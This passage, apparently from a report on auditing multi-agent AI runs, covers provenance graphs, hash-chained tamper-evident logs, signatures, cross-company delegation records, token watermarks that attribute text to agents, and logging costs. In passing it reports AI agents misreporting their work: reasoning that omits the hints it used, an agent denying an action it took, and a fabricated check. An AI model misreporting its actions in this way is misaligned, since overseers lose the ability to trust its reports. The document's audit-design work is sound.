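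Planted errors give reliable labels, but they may not resemble the errors that matter most. Many of the faults in *When Agentic Executions Fail* are technical, such as corrupted tool output or long delays, but in the subsidy run every tool worked and the page was intact.

### Scoring a graph when several are right

A provenance graph raises the same problem for every link. Annotators may disagree about whether claim 12 depends on note 1, which the writer read but didn't need. They may also disagree about whether the writer started because the notes arrived or because the lead agent's plan called for a draft. As Wang and colleagues point out, a test that accepts only one correct graph partly measures how well a system predicts the annotators' habits.

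When annotators disagree about which links belong in the graph, a benchmark could accept any graph from a set they consider consistent with the trace. It could also score each link separately and give more weight to links that more annotators marked. Suppose three annotators link claim 12 to note 2, and one of them also links it to note 1. A system that finds only the link to note 2 would then recover 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the weighted links, rather than the 50% it would get if both links counted equally.

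The remaining option is to score against a minimal graph, which keeps only the links that reruns show to be necessary. This settles the argument about note 1, but it discards genuine duplicates. If notes 2 and 4 both contained the $5,000 figure, either would be enough to explain the claim, and the minimal graph would drop one of them.

Wang and colleagues leave the choice of method open, but they want every benchmark to report how much its annotators agreed, because no system can meaningfully score above that level. They also want logged links, which anyone can check against the log, scored separately from inferred links, which are judgements.

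None of the 25 benchmark entries in Wang and colleagues' catalogue tests the complete chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer and any repair. Citation benchmarks label which sources support a claim but don't cover the agents' tool calls, and multi-agent benchmarks label the faulty agent but not what each claim depended on. The catalogue isn't exhaustive. It omits Who&When and TraceElephant, but they don't test the complete chain either, since each labels one agent and one step per failure. TraceElephant does supply systems that researchers can rerun, but not the labelled links that Wang and colleagues also find missing.

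### Choosing a level

The homeowner needs claim-level records, which link claim 12 to the version of the page that the agent read, with its date and a judgement of whether the page supports the claim. An operator that wants to know which reports came from a faulty version of its product needs only run-level records. If an agent could also apply for the grant, the operator would want parameter-level records to check where a bank account number came from before the agent submitted the form.

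Records of steps and tool calls serve developers and auditors best. For an agent that auditors will examine, Wang and colleagues advise keeping logs at the step level and spending money on the ability to rerun steps and a fixed procedure for judging whether sources support claims, rather than on word-level logs. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that each step's record should also include everything the agent received.

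The operator can wait to trace finer links until someone disputes a claim. A court that cares only about claim 12 has to consider 200 possible dependencies instead of 6,000, and the step record already points to note 2. Rerunning the writer 20 times, ten with the note and ten without, might be enough to show whether the claim depends on it. But the operator can run that test only if it saved the writer's exact input and still has access to the same model.

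## Who writes the record, and can an outsider trust it?

Suppose the operator of the subsidy system did save everything, including the exact input of each step. If the homeowner sues over claim 12, the operator will supply the file, and it has an interest in what the file contains. A court or an auditor would want to know where each link in the record came from and whether anyone could have changed it since the run.

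### Logged, inferred and self-reported links

Wang and colleagues label every link in a provenance graph by its origin, as logged, inferred or self-reported. The software that runs the agents records a logged link as the event happens, such as when search agent 2 opens the 2024 rates page. A person or a model adds an inferred link afterwards. For example, an investigator might rerun the writing agent without note 2, see that claim 12 disappears, and infer a link between the two. A self-reported link comes from the agent itself, as when the writing agent cites the 2024 page for claim 12.

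A relation's type limits which origins it can have. Software can log that a step used a page or produced a note, because it carries out those operations itself. Whether a claim depends on a note is always inferred. Whether a page supports a claim is inferred if a separate judge decides it, and self-reported if the agent asserts it.

The software also logs what agents write, so a self-report is easy to mistake for a logged link. Suppose the checker writes that it compared the date on the page with the current year. The trace will contain that sentence, with the right agent's name and the right time. This shows that the checker wrote the sentence, but not that it made the comparison. A logged comparison would need its own entry, perhaps from a date-checking tool that the checker called. In Gritta and colleagues' audit, the lack of such an entry exposed the made-up calculation.

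### Why an agent's own account is weakest

A model generates citations the same way it generates the rest of its text, so it can get them wrong too. SourceCheckup (2025) checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources in medical answers from seven models. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Those models are old now, but Hirsch and colleagues also found frequent citation mistakes in their 2026 tests of research agents. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment showed that even a citation that supports its claim can misstate where the claim came from.

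An agent's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, even though it appears before the answer and often mentions particular sources. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Current models may do better or worse. Wang and colleagues class any link taken from an agent's reasoning as self-reported, because the model produces that reasoning and it is not an observation of the computation behind the answer. A model can, for instance, act on a stored memory that it never mentions.

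Agents also sometimes give false accounts of their own actions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had denied doing something it had done.

Self-reports are still useful as leads, though much less so as evidence. If the writer's reasoning mentions note 2, an investigator can start by rerunning the writer without note 2 instead of working through 200 items. But Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, says that an agent's explanation of a transaction is "worth very little" in a dispute. He prefers limits enforced outside the model, as in a ServiceNow demonstration where an agent could issue refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and the surrounding software stopped a $40 request regardless of the model's assessment. That software could also record the refusal, so nobody had to ask the agent. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent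 that only drafts summaries, but not for one that spends money, commits a business or advises a customer. The subsidy report arguably belongs in the second group.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Logged links are the most reliable of the three, but only if nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it. An ordinary log is a file, and whoever holds the file can change it. A tamper-evident log lets someone else detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

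It relies on a hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from any piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. Each entry in the log gets a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(entry i, h_(i−1))

Here H is the hash function and h_i is the hash stored with entry i. Five entries from the subsidy run would form this chain:

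```
1  lead agent assigns the amounts question   h1 = H(entry 1, start value)
2  search agent 2 opens the 2024 page        h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
3  search agent 2 writes note 2              h3 = H(entry 3, h2)
4  writer receives note 2                    h4 = H(entry 4, h3)
5  checker passes claim 12                   h5 = H(entry 5, h4)
```

When the run ends, the operator gives h5 to an outsider, such as an auditor or a public register, which stores it with the date. The outsider doesn't need the entries. If a dispute arises a year later, the operator hands over the log, and the auditor recomputes every hash from the first entry and compares the last hash with the stored copy.

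Suppose the operator changes entry 2 so that search agent 2 appears to have opened the current page. This changes h2 and, because each hash goes into the next, every hash after it, so the auditor's result no longer matches h5. If the operator deletes the checker's entry, the chain ends in h4 instead of h5. Swapping entries 3 and 4, to make it look as if the writer started before note 2 existed, changes every hash from h3 on.

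The chain would achieve little without the outsider. An operator that edits entry 2 can quickly recompute all the later hashes, and the new chain will be consistent. Only the lodged copy of h5 reveals the edit. A mismatch doesn't show which entry changed, but if the operator had also lodged h3, and h3 still matched, the auditor would know that the changed entry came after entry 3.

A tamper-evident log has three important limits. It can't reveal an event that never entered the log, such as a page that search agent 2 opened through a tool the logging software didn't cover. It also can't reveal that an entry was false from the start. If the software writes "date checked" whenever the checker finishes, the log will keep that entry even when the checker never looked at the date. Finally, it can't reveal changes the operator made before lodging the hash. An operator that lodges one hash each midnight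 has all day to alter the record of that morning's runs. Lodging more often shortens this period but doesn't eliminate it.

An operator could also keep two versions of a run, send the outsider a hash of each, and later present whichever version suited it. To prevent this, the outsider has to number the hashes it receives and make sure each run has only one chain.

Even a legitimate change, such as blanking out the homeowner's name, alters an entry's hash just as a forgery would, so privacy and verification can conflict. Long documents are less of a problem, because the rates page, for example, can be stored separately and the entry can contain only its hash.

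Few agent systems seem to have tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. Wang and colleagues found no mention of these in the published descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed, including Souza and colleagues' PROV-AGENT, though some of those systems may have protections that their descriptions leave out. Without such protections, an outsider can trust a trace only as much as they trust whoever holds it.

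### Signatures and attested hardware

A hash chain can show that nobody changed the log after a certain date, but it takes a digital signature to show who wrote it. The signer uses a private key to produce a string that depends on both the key and the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the operator signs h5, it can't plausibly say later that the log came from somewhere else, unless somebody stole its key.

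A signature's value as evidence depends on who controls the key. If all seven agents' keys are stored on the operator's server, the operator can sign as any of them. The signature on note 2 would then identify the company but be weak evidence that search agent 2 wrote the note.

It also has to be clear what the key identifies. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a recent standards discussion of the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. A thousand copies of search agent 2 might be running at once, and only one misread the page for this homeowner. A developer would need to know which copy it was, while a court might need only the company's name.

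Hardware attestation helps an outsider check whether the operator has altered the logging software itself. As the software loads, a protected part of the machine computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the operator can't extract. The outsider compares this hash with the hash of an inspected version. A match is good evidence that the inspected software wrote the log.

An attested record can still contain mistakes. In the subsidy run, unaltered software on a sound machine would have accurately recorded that the checker passed claim 12, even though the checker was wrong. Attestation also doesn't establish that the inspected software was free of bugs or captured every event. If the operator rents a model from another company, an attestation of the operator's machine covers the request and the reply but not what happened on the model provider's side. Attackers may also target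 the agent instead of the log. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that when software pauses an agent and later restores it, the saved state is open to attack. If someone altered search agent 2's saved state before it resumed, an untampered log would accurately record what the altered agent then did.

### When the chain crosses companies

So far a single operator has run all seven agents. Suppose instead that search agent 4, which looks for approved installers, belongs to another company. The two companies might connect their agents through A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol Google introduced in 2025. Under A2A, an agent advertises what it can do, accepts tasks and returns results, but it doesn't have to reveal its memory, tools or reasoning, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep private. The operator's record would therefore contain only the request and the reply. If search agent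 4 passed part of the work to two further agents, a count of seven would be too low, and the operator would have no way of knowing.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to connect the records of different companies. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong, but each company has records of only its own part.

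In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, each party records its own behaviour. The user's side records prompts and approvals, the agents record their actions and delegations, and outside services record what they carried out. A small packet of information travels with each request so that an auditor can later put these records together. The packet contains a trace identifier that stays the same along the whole chain, references to earlier events, and the identities of whoever is acting and whoever they are acting for. Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend W3C's existing standard for passing trace identifiers between web services, which doesn't cover identity, delegation or permissions.

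In the subsidy run, the installers company would receive the identifier with the lead agent's request and store it beside its own entries. An auditor could then ask both companies for all entries under that identifier. No central body has to watch the run, which is an advantage because few companies would agree to one. But the identifier doesn't show that the entries are true or complete, and if the installers company fails to pass it on to a subcontractor, the auditor can't use it to find the subcontractor's entries.

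Signed receipts at each handoff would make the joined record harder to dispute. One simple version works like this:

1. The lead agent's company signs the hash of its request, together with the trace identifier and the time.
2. The installers company checks that the hash matches the request it received, and signs the same details as a receipt.
3. When the list of installers is ready, the two companies repeat the exchange in the other direction.
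4. Each company keeps the other's signatures.

If the installers company later says that nobody asked for *approved* installers, the request it signed will show that someone did. The operator can't replace the list with a better one and blame the other company for the original. The receipts don't show whether the list was right or how the company compiled it. They also don't help much if the two companies agree on a false story, though lodging the receipts with an outsider would at least stop them from inventing the story later.

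Kühlewind and Birkholz use "receipt" slightly differently, to mean an independent log's confirmation that it has registered a record. The receipt makes it hard to deny later that the record existed. In their approach, an audit system can have receipts, attestation, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence needs to be.

They are firmer about keeping the record store logically separate from the agent. An agent that records itself can produce useful monitoring data, but it can't, on its own, give a third party evidence that the agent's side is unable to deny. They also allow a less demanding arrangement, in which each agent has its own store and sends copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. This requires more trust in the operators, but if the installers company deleted an entry it had already sent, the lead agent's company would still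 have the copy.

A record of who asked whom also leaves out whether the request was allowed. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that when an agent from company A calls on company B, company B has to judge permissions issued under A's system, usually without any prior agreement about that interaction. Each handoff should only be able to narrow the permissions, but existing access tokens typically carry a fixed list of them, and a company further down the chain can't verify from the token alone that nobody has widened the list. This matters little for a report that anyone could have compiled from public pages, but it would matter a great deal if the agents could apply for the grant in the homeowner's name. Permissions can also change during a run, for instance when the homeowner approves the application halfway through, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want the record to include each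 change.

### The discussion at IETF 127

These proposals are at an early stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Kühlewind, of Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, submitted theirs as individuals, and it has no formal standing. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a meeting on how to audit agents that act across several services and organisations. The request was unsuccessful at first, and its status changed to "declined" on 6 July.

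The AUDIT session took place at the following meeting, IETF 127, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. It was a "birds of a feather" session, where participants explore whether a topic deserves a working group. The IETF agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. It included a short talk by Kühlewind on the difference between logging and auditing, and three use cases, one of them about ordinary users. The longest item was a 30-minute open discussion of the scope and charter. In November, participants were still discussing what a standard should cover, so a common format for records that cross companies is presumably some way off.

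Flanagan, who wrote about the meeting afterwards, thinks liability is perhaps the strongest reason to identify agents, but doubts that everyone in a transaction needs the same information. For example, the installation company may need proof that the lead agent has permission to ask, but not the homeowner's identity. A trace identifier that helps an auditor could also help companies piece together one person's activities across many services.

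### Finding the agents when the log is gone

All of this assumes that a log exists and that someone can access it. If the homeowner pastes the report into an email to a neighbour, the neighbour has only the text. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to embed some of the record in the text itself. Their method, implicit execution tracing, gives each agent a secret key that slightly alters its choice of words.

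A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every item in its vocabulary a score. Implicit execution tracing changes those scores in several steps:

1. The agent's key and the preceding token determine a shuffled order of the whole vocabulary.
2. The software lays a fixed wave-like pattern over the shuffled vocabulary, which raises some scores a little and lowers others.
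3. It puts the vocabulary back in its normal order, and the model picks a token from the adjusted scores.

The shuffle changes with every preceding token, so the agent doesn't develop favourite words that a reader might notice. Over a long enough passage, though, more of its tokens fall on the raised parts of its own pattern than chance would predict.

An auditor who wants to know who wrote a passage needs a registry of all the agents' keys. For each token in the text, the auditor works out where it falls on each agent's pattern, which gives a value x_j(a) for token j and agent a. The auditor then averages these values over a sliding window of w tokens:

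f(t, a) = (1/w) · Σ x_j(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

If the writer produced the passage, the average for the writer's key should be clearly positive and the averages for the other keys close to zero. To find where one agent's text ends and another's begins, the software tracks the top-scoring agent's lead over the runner-up and looks for points where that lead changes. It assigns each stretch between these points to the agent with the highest score. A window of 64 tokens, or a few sentences, worked best, because shorter windows are noisy and longer ones blur the boundaries.

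Nian and colleagues tested this on three arrangements of four to six agents, all running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. The table gives the results for agents arranged in a chain, alongside several alternatives.

| Method | 4 agents | 5 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit execution tracing | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| Unigram, an existing watermark with a key per agent | 83% | 77% | 74% |
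| KGW, another existing watermark with a key per agent | 82% | 79% | 79% |
| Comparison with each agent's typical text, no watermark | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini reading the text | 32% | 26% | 20% |

Random guessing would score 25% with four agents and about 17% with six, so GPT-5-mini did only slightly better than chance. The comparison with typical text uses no secret signal and still gets about three-quarters of the tokens right, presumably because agents with different roles write about different things. The signal therefore adds about ten percentage points in these tests. It might add more where several agents do the same job, as the four search agents do in the subsidy run.

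Spare keys in the registry reduced accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when there were four active agents and 12 keys to choose from, which is encouraging for a registry that covers many companies. The signal had no significant effect on the agents' scores in arithmetic and school mathematics, although 100 problems in each set could be too few to detect a small effect.

The recovered names also helped somewhat in finding errors. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from the failed runs in Who&When and asked a small Llama model which agent was responsible. The model was right at most 4% of the time without the signal and 22% to 24% of the time with it, depending on the prompting method. With the same methods, it was right 33% to 54% of the time on transcripts that still had their names. Accuracy in identifying the step that went wrong improved much less.

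### What rewriting does to the signal

Ordinary handling of the text does limited damage to the signal. Cutting off the last quarter barely affected accuracy, and replacing names and email addresses with placeholders had little effect in most settings. Translating the text into another language and back lowered accuracy by 2.4% for French and 5.3% for Chinese. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6%. In these rewriting tests the software was given the points where each agent's text began and ended, so the losses could be larger when it has to find them. None of the changes was a deliberate attempt to remove the signal, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erases it.

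Research systems heavily rewrite what their agents produce. The test texts joined the agents' messages end to end, so each agent's wording was preserved, but in the subsidy run the writer turned four sets of notes into a single report. The decoder would correctly attribute claim 12 to the writer, which chose the words, and would find no sign of search agent 2, which made the mistake. The method also recovers only the order in which agents appear in the text, which Nian and colleagues distinguish from who communicated with whom.

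Relying on such a signal in court would be risky. Nian and colleagues assume that every agent cooperates and that the auditor is honest, and they leave forgery and deliberate removal outside their scope. The auditor holds the same secret keys that produce the signal, so a dishonest auditor, or anyone who stole the registry, could generate text in any agent's name. A digital signature avoids this problem because the auditor needs only a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Producing the signal also requires control over the model's token scores, which companies that rent a model often don't have.

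The signal would be more useful for finding the right log. If an auditor received the forwarded email and the registry pointed to a particular company's writer, the auditor would know whom to ask for the full record.

### Symbolic chronicles

Chang and Echizen's 2025 proposal also hides its record in the choice of words, but it preserves that record better when one agent replaces another's text. Under implicit execution tracing, each agent marks only its own words, whereas in this proposal each agent passes on the whole history so far, called a symbolic chronicle. With three agents and a limit of four steps, the chronicle might be [2, 0, 0, 0] after agent 2 writes. When agent 3 takes over, the software reads that chronicle from the text, changes it to [2, 3, 0, 0], and hides the new version in agent 3's wording. Even if agent 3 discards every word agent 2 wrote, the final text will still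 show that agent 2 came first.

A codebook lists the favoured words for each possible chronicle, and the results depended on how strongly the software favoured them. A weak bias led to errors that passed from one agent to the next, so accuracy fell as the chain grew longer. A stronger bias gave near-perfect accuracy in every setting tested but made the text less natural, as measured by the probability the model assigned to it. These results come from a model with one billion parameters writing passages of at most 150 tokens. The experiments didn't test translation of the kind that Nian and colleagues tried, or editing by people.

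A chronicle shows which agents took part and in what order, but not which agent wrote which sentence, so it can't connect claim 12 to a particular agent. It can also record only one agent at each step. The subsidy writer received notes from four search agents that had worked in parallel, each with its own history, and Chang and Echizen's scheme has no rule for merging those histories. Even a perfect decoder would have to show the four searches as happening one after another, which they didn't. The scheme is also open to forgery because the link between chronicles and words isn't tied to a separate secret for each agent. Any participant with the codebook could write a false history into its text, including one that omits its own involvement.

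## What does it cost to keep the record?

If the homeowner disputes claim 12 a year after the run, the operator will need the writer's exact input. Storing that input for every answer is one of the smaller costs of keeping a record. It sounds expensive mainly because the usual way of logging model calls saves the same text repeatedly, but that repetition is easy to remove.

### Why logs grow with the square of a run's length

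A language model remembers nothing between calls. On every turn, the agent's software therefore sends it the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies and the results of its tool calls. Robert (2026), in *How Laminar compresses agent traces by 20x*, a post from a company that sells agent monitoring, works out what happens when a log saves the full input of every call. If each turn adds one message, turn 1 stores one message, turn 2 stores two, and a run of k turns stores

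1 + 2 + 3 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2

messages, of which only k are new. A 10-turn run stores 55 messages and a 50-turn run stores 1,275. Doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples its log.

Suppose the lead agent in the subsidy run takes 30 turns, each of the six subagents takes 50, and the average message is 4 KB, or about 1,000 tokens.

| | Model calls | Stored copies | Distinct messages |
|---|---|---|---|
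| Lead agent | 30 | 465 | 30 |
| Six subagents | 300 | 6 × 1,275 = 7,650 | 300 |
| Total | 330 | 8,115 | 330 |
| Size | | 32.5 MB | 1.3 MB |

About 96% of this log is repetition. In much longer runs, the log's growth slows because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. Robert says many frameworks summarise or drop old messages when the context is about 80% full, which limits the input of one call to about 3.2 MB for a model with a million-token context. The subagents here reach only about 50,000 tokens, so they never hit that limit. An OpenTelemetry trace with default settings avoids the repetition by leaving out the messages.

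### Storage compared with the cost of the answer

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges $0.0265 per GB per month for the first 50 TB of data in searchable tables, according to its *Amazon S3* page. The table below applies that rate to the whole record of a service that produces a million such answers a day.

| | Every copy | Each message once |
|---|---|---|
| One day's records | 32.5 TB | 1.3 TB |
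| Storing one day's records for a month | $860 | $35 |
| Storing one day's records for a year | $10,300 | $420 |
| Monthly bill once the operator holds a full year of records | $314,000 | $12,800 |

Ordinary S3 storage would reduce the $314,000 to about $250,000, at the volume rates listed by Toor, of the storage company Cloudian.

These are large bills, but generating the answers costs far more. According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026, when both prices double. The 8,115 messages sent in the subsidy run come to about 8.1 million input tokens, or $6.09 at full price. Providers charge less for text that they have recently processed and cached, and Google lists a cached rate of $0.075. If the 330 new messages cost the full price and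 the 7,785 repeats cost the cached rate, the input for one answer costs

0.33 × $0.75 + 7.785 × $0.075 ≈ $0.83

This leaves out output tokens and the hourly fee for holding the cache, so a day's answers would cost at least $830,000 to generate. Storing every copy of every message for a year would add just over 1% to that, and storing each message once would add about 0.05%.

The estimate of 83 cents may be low. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Google Gemini Deep Research Costs*, a developer reported paying about $200 a day for around 80 research runs, or $2.50 each. Another post on the forum, *Agent’s own prior output is the #1 uncached cost driver at 35.2%*, reports that input made up 98% of the cost of a coding session with 2,422 steps, and output less than 2%. An operator that resends the history this often has already paid much more to process it repeatedly than it would pay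 to store it.

### What agent frameworks leave on disk

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software kit that also determines what data is saved. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentFootprint, a benchmark that measures how much data a run leaves on disk. The paper reports 1,061 runs with eight frameworks. In the main test, an agent answered five questions about ten documents totalling 600 KB and was told to reread some of the documents. All the frameworks used the same model, tools and tasks, and each saved its data as its own documentation describes.

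| Framework | Correct answers | Kept per task | Growth exponent | History score | Kept after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 5.10 MB | 1.74 | 3 | 0.50 MB |
| AutoGen | 86% | 2.49 MB | 1.95 | 3 | 0.07 MB |
| InfiAgent | 100% | 2.12 MB | 1.15 | 3 | 0.36 MB |
| Agno | 99.3% | 1.15 MB | 0.98 | 3 | 0.06 MB |
| LlamaIndex | 100% | 0.93 MB | 1.88 | 3 | 0.09 MB |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 100% | 0.33 MB | 0.73 | 3 | 0.07 MB |
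| CrewAI | 100% | 0.32 MB | 1.20 | 1 | 0.05 MB |
| SmolAgents | 100% | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Among the frameworks that saved any data and got every answer right, LangGraph stored 15.7 times as much as CrewAI. That comparison is a little unfair to LangGraph, because nobody could rebuild the conversation from CrewAI's files. OpenAI's kit is a better comparison, because it got the top history score while storing about a fifteenth as much as LangGraph.

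The history score measures whether the saved files are enough to rebuild the conversation that the model received at a given step. A framework scores 0 if it saves nothing, 1 if its files don't separate one model call from the next, 2 if they separate the calls but lack complete tool results, and 3 if they contain a complete and exact record. To check the top scores, Yu and colleagues recorded 194 model calls as they happened, then rebuilt all 194 conversations from the saved files. However, they used their own recording to tell where each call began and ended. Three of the six top-scoring frameworks also don't save the agent's standing instructions, so even a score of 3 doesn't guarantee that an investigator could see everything the writer saw. Chen and colleagues found that missing inputs make errors much harder to trace.

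Some of the 15.7-fold difference could come from the agents' behaviour, since an agent that rereads more documents has more to save. To remove this factor, Yu and colleagues replayed one scripted run, with 183 KB of file contents and a single answer, through the seven frameworks that save data. LlamaIndex kept 188 KB and InfiAgent kept 1,254 KB, a 6.7-fold difference that comes entirely from how the frameworks save a run.

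The growth exponent α describes how the amount kept, S, rises with the number of rounds, T:

S ∝ T^α

Doubling the length of a run doubles the stored data if α is 1 and quadruples it if α is 2. The test had an agent reread a 2 KB status file 25, 50, 100 or 200 times. Over that range, the k(k + 1)/2 formula predicts an exponent of about 1.98. LangGraph, LlamaIndex and AutoGen, which save the full history at every step, came fairly close to that. After 200 readings, LangGraph had kept 323 MB. LlamaIndex had kept about 56 MB, but its newest snapshot was only 645 KB, so deleting the older ones would remove nearly all of the growth.

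Yu and colleagues also measured a live system that prepares supply-chain quotes. It runs on InfiAgent, which Yu helped develop. Across eight tasks, the system kept a median of 715 KB per task, and the 90th percentile was 81 MB. One task left 131 MB: 79 MB of logs and other framework data, 49 MB of input and reference files, and 2.6 MB of finished work. The operator reports that the whole system has accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 rounds of work. At AWS's table rate, storing all of it would cost about $1.50 a month.

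Yu and colleagues found no detectable link between log size and agents' success in 108 sets of published logs from coding agents, which ranged from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB per task. When they switched off saving in five frameworks, accuracy stayed about the same. An operator that keeps no record therefore loses little at the time, and notices what is missing only when something goes wrong.

The benchmark covers only particular versions of the frameworks and mostly short tasks, and it runs a simple starter agent rather than a team of seven. It measures local files, not copies that a framework may send to an online monitoring service. The growth exponents come from one repetitive task at four lengths. The frameworks' defaults serve different purposes, such as resuming an interrupted workflow, so the additional data isn't all waste. When Yu and colleagues compared only the data needed for conversation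 history, the spread between frameworks fell from 15.7-fold to 3.9-fold. Starting each run with an empty disk can understate how much data a framework stores in everyday use. Ten identical tasks in one continuing LangGraph session left 95 MB, compared with 5.8 MB in ten separate sessions.

### Storing each message once

Content-addressed storage keeps one copy of each distinct item and refers to it by a hash of its content. According to Robert, Laminar's system hashes every message and saves the text only if the hash is new to that run. The entry for each model call holds a list of 32-byte hashes, which the system uses to rebuild the full input when someone opens the trace. For the subsidy run, this means 1.3 MB of messages and 0.26 MB of hashes. The number of hashes still grows with the square of the run's length, but each hash is 1/125 the size of the message it replaces.

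Robert says the change cut customers' storage 20-fold on average, although the same post gives 5 to 10 times for "realistic long-running agents". Both figures come from a company selling the product. Yu and colleagues tested the idea with a program of about 300 lines that replaced long pieces of text with hashes in the files from 70 finished runs. This cut storage by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, depending on the framework. The reduction was largest for AutoGen because its event log and snapshots repeat the same messages. All 310 files passed the restoration checks, and every framework's history score stayed the same. The frameworks can't yet use the smaller files directly, so someone has to restore them first.

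Ordinary compression would save even more space than content-addressed storage, shrinking LangGraph's 5.10 MB to about 0.04 MB instead of 0.50 MB. Content-addressed storage keeps many near-copies of LangGraph's saved states because the states change slightly at every turn, which changes their hashes. But an investigator would have to unpack the whole compressed archive to read one message.

Looking for repeated blocks in the raw files may not help much either. When Yu and colleagues tried this on a LangGraph store, they found almost no repetition, although the store held the same content about 12 times. The database had split long texts across its pages in different places, so the copies no longer lined up. Removing duplicates message by message would work better.

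### What older provenance stores found

Scientific databases had the same problem in the 2000s. *Compressing Provenance Graphs* (Xie, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, 2011) gives two examples. The PReServ provenance store held 1 MB of provenance for 100 KB of data, and MiMI, an online protein database, had 6 GB of provenance for 270 MB of data, or 22 times as much. The ratio was similar in the large supply-chain task, where the framework's own data was about 30 times the size of the finished work.

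Chapman, Jagadish and Ramanan proposed two kinds of remedy in *Efficient Provenance Storage* (2008). Factorisation stores one copy of each part that several histories share. The shared part can be a whole history, a single step or one input to a step. For example, if three claims in the subsidy report came from note 2, they could share one record of the search that produced the note. Inheritance leaves out a history that a reader can infer from another. A sentence in note 2 has the same history as the note, so it doesn't need its own record.

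Xie and colleagues say these methods compress well only when each item carries its complete history. Many systems instead store links from each item to its immediate sources, as PROV graphs usually do. Xie and colleagues adapted a technique for compressing maps of the web to these link-based records. Two programs that read many of the same files have similar lists of sources, so the second list can be stored as its differences from the first. This made the graphs up to 3.31 times smaller.

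Their later paper, *Evaluation of a Hybrid Approach for Efficient Provenance Storage* (Xie, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, 2013), added a dictionary for repeated text. In one trace, duplicates made up 76% of the information describing files and programs. Xie and colleagues ruled out any compression that loses detail, since one missing link can cut the path back to a source. In agent records, messages probably take up nearly all the space, so removing repeated text should save more space than compressing the graph of links.

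The system in *Compact, Tamper-Resistant Archival of Fine-Grained Provenance* (Zheng and Ives, 2021) uses hashes to save space and reveal tampering. It gives each result a hash that depends on the operation and the hashes of its inputs. If two analyses perform the same operation on the same data, they get the same hash, so the system stores their shared history once. If someone changes an input, the hashes of everything derived from it no longer match, much as in a hash chain.

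This protection added 40% to 90% to the stored data with full-length hashes and 15% to 39% with 64-bit hashes. The shorter hashes produced no accidental matches in the tests, but an attacker could create one fairly easily. When more than about 45% to 75% of the input values were unique, depending on the task, a plain text record took less space.

### Costs beyond storage

Recording a run can slow it down. In Zheng and Ives' tests, most of the analyses took 10% to 30% longer with provenance recording switched on, and one took about five times as long because it produced a huge number of intermediate results. Recording should slow agents down less, because a model call often takes seconds and saving its text takes far less time, but there is little direct evidence of this.

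Searching the record can cost more than storing it. In an AWS example, an index that finds text by its meaning has 500 million entries and handles 10 million searches a month. Storing the index costs $176.52 a month, and searching it costs $1,045.88. At those prices, adding the 330 million new messages from one day of answers to an index would cost about $390, plus $117 a month for storing the index. Storing the messages themselves costs only $35 a month. An operator that only needs to look up a disputed report by its run identifier can avoid most of these costs.

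Having a model review the records costs much more than storing them. At the Gemini 3.8 Flash price, reading the 330 distinct messages once costs about 25 cents per answer, or $250,000 for a day's answers. Checking only the 30 claims, each against a 4 KB passage from its source, would cost about 2 cents per answer for input. That is still around 50 times the cost of storing the distinct messages for a year.

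Reruns are affordable only for selected claims. If the writer produces the report in its last call, which includes 50 messages, repeating that call costs about 4 cents plus the cost of the output. The 20 reruns that might settle the dispute over claim 12 would cost less than a dollar. Testing all 200 items in the writer's context ten times each would cost at least $75, or about 90 times the input cost of the original answer. Human review is slower, and took Zhang and colleagues' experts nearly half an hour per failed run.

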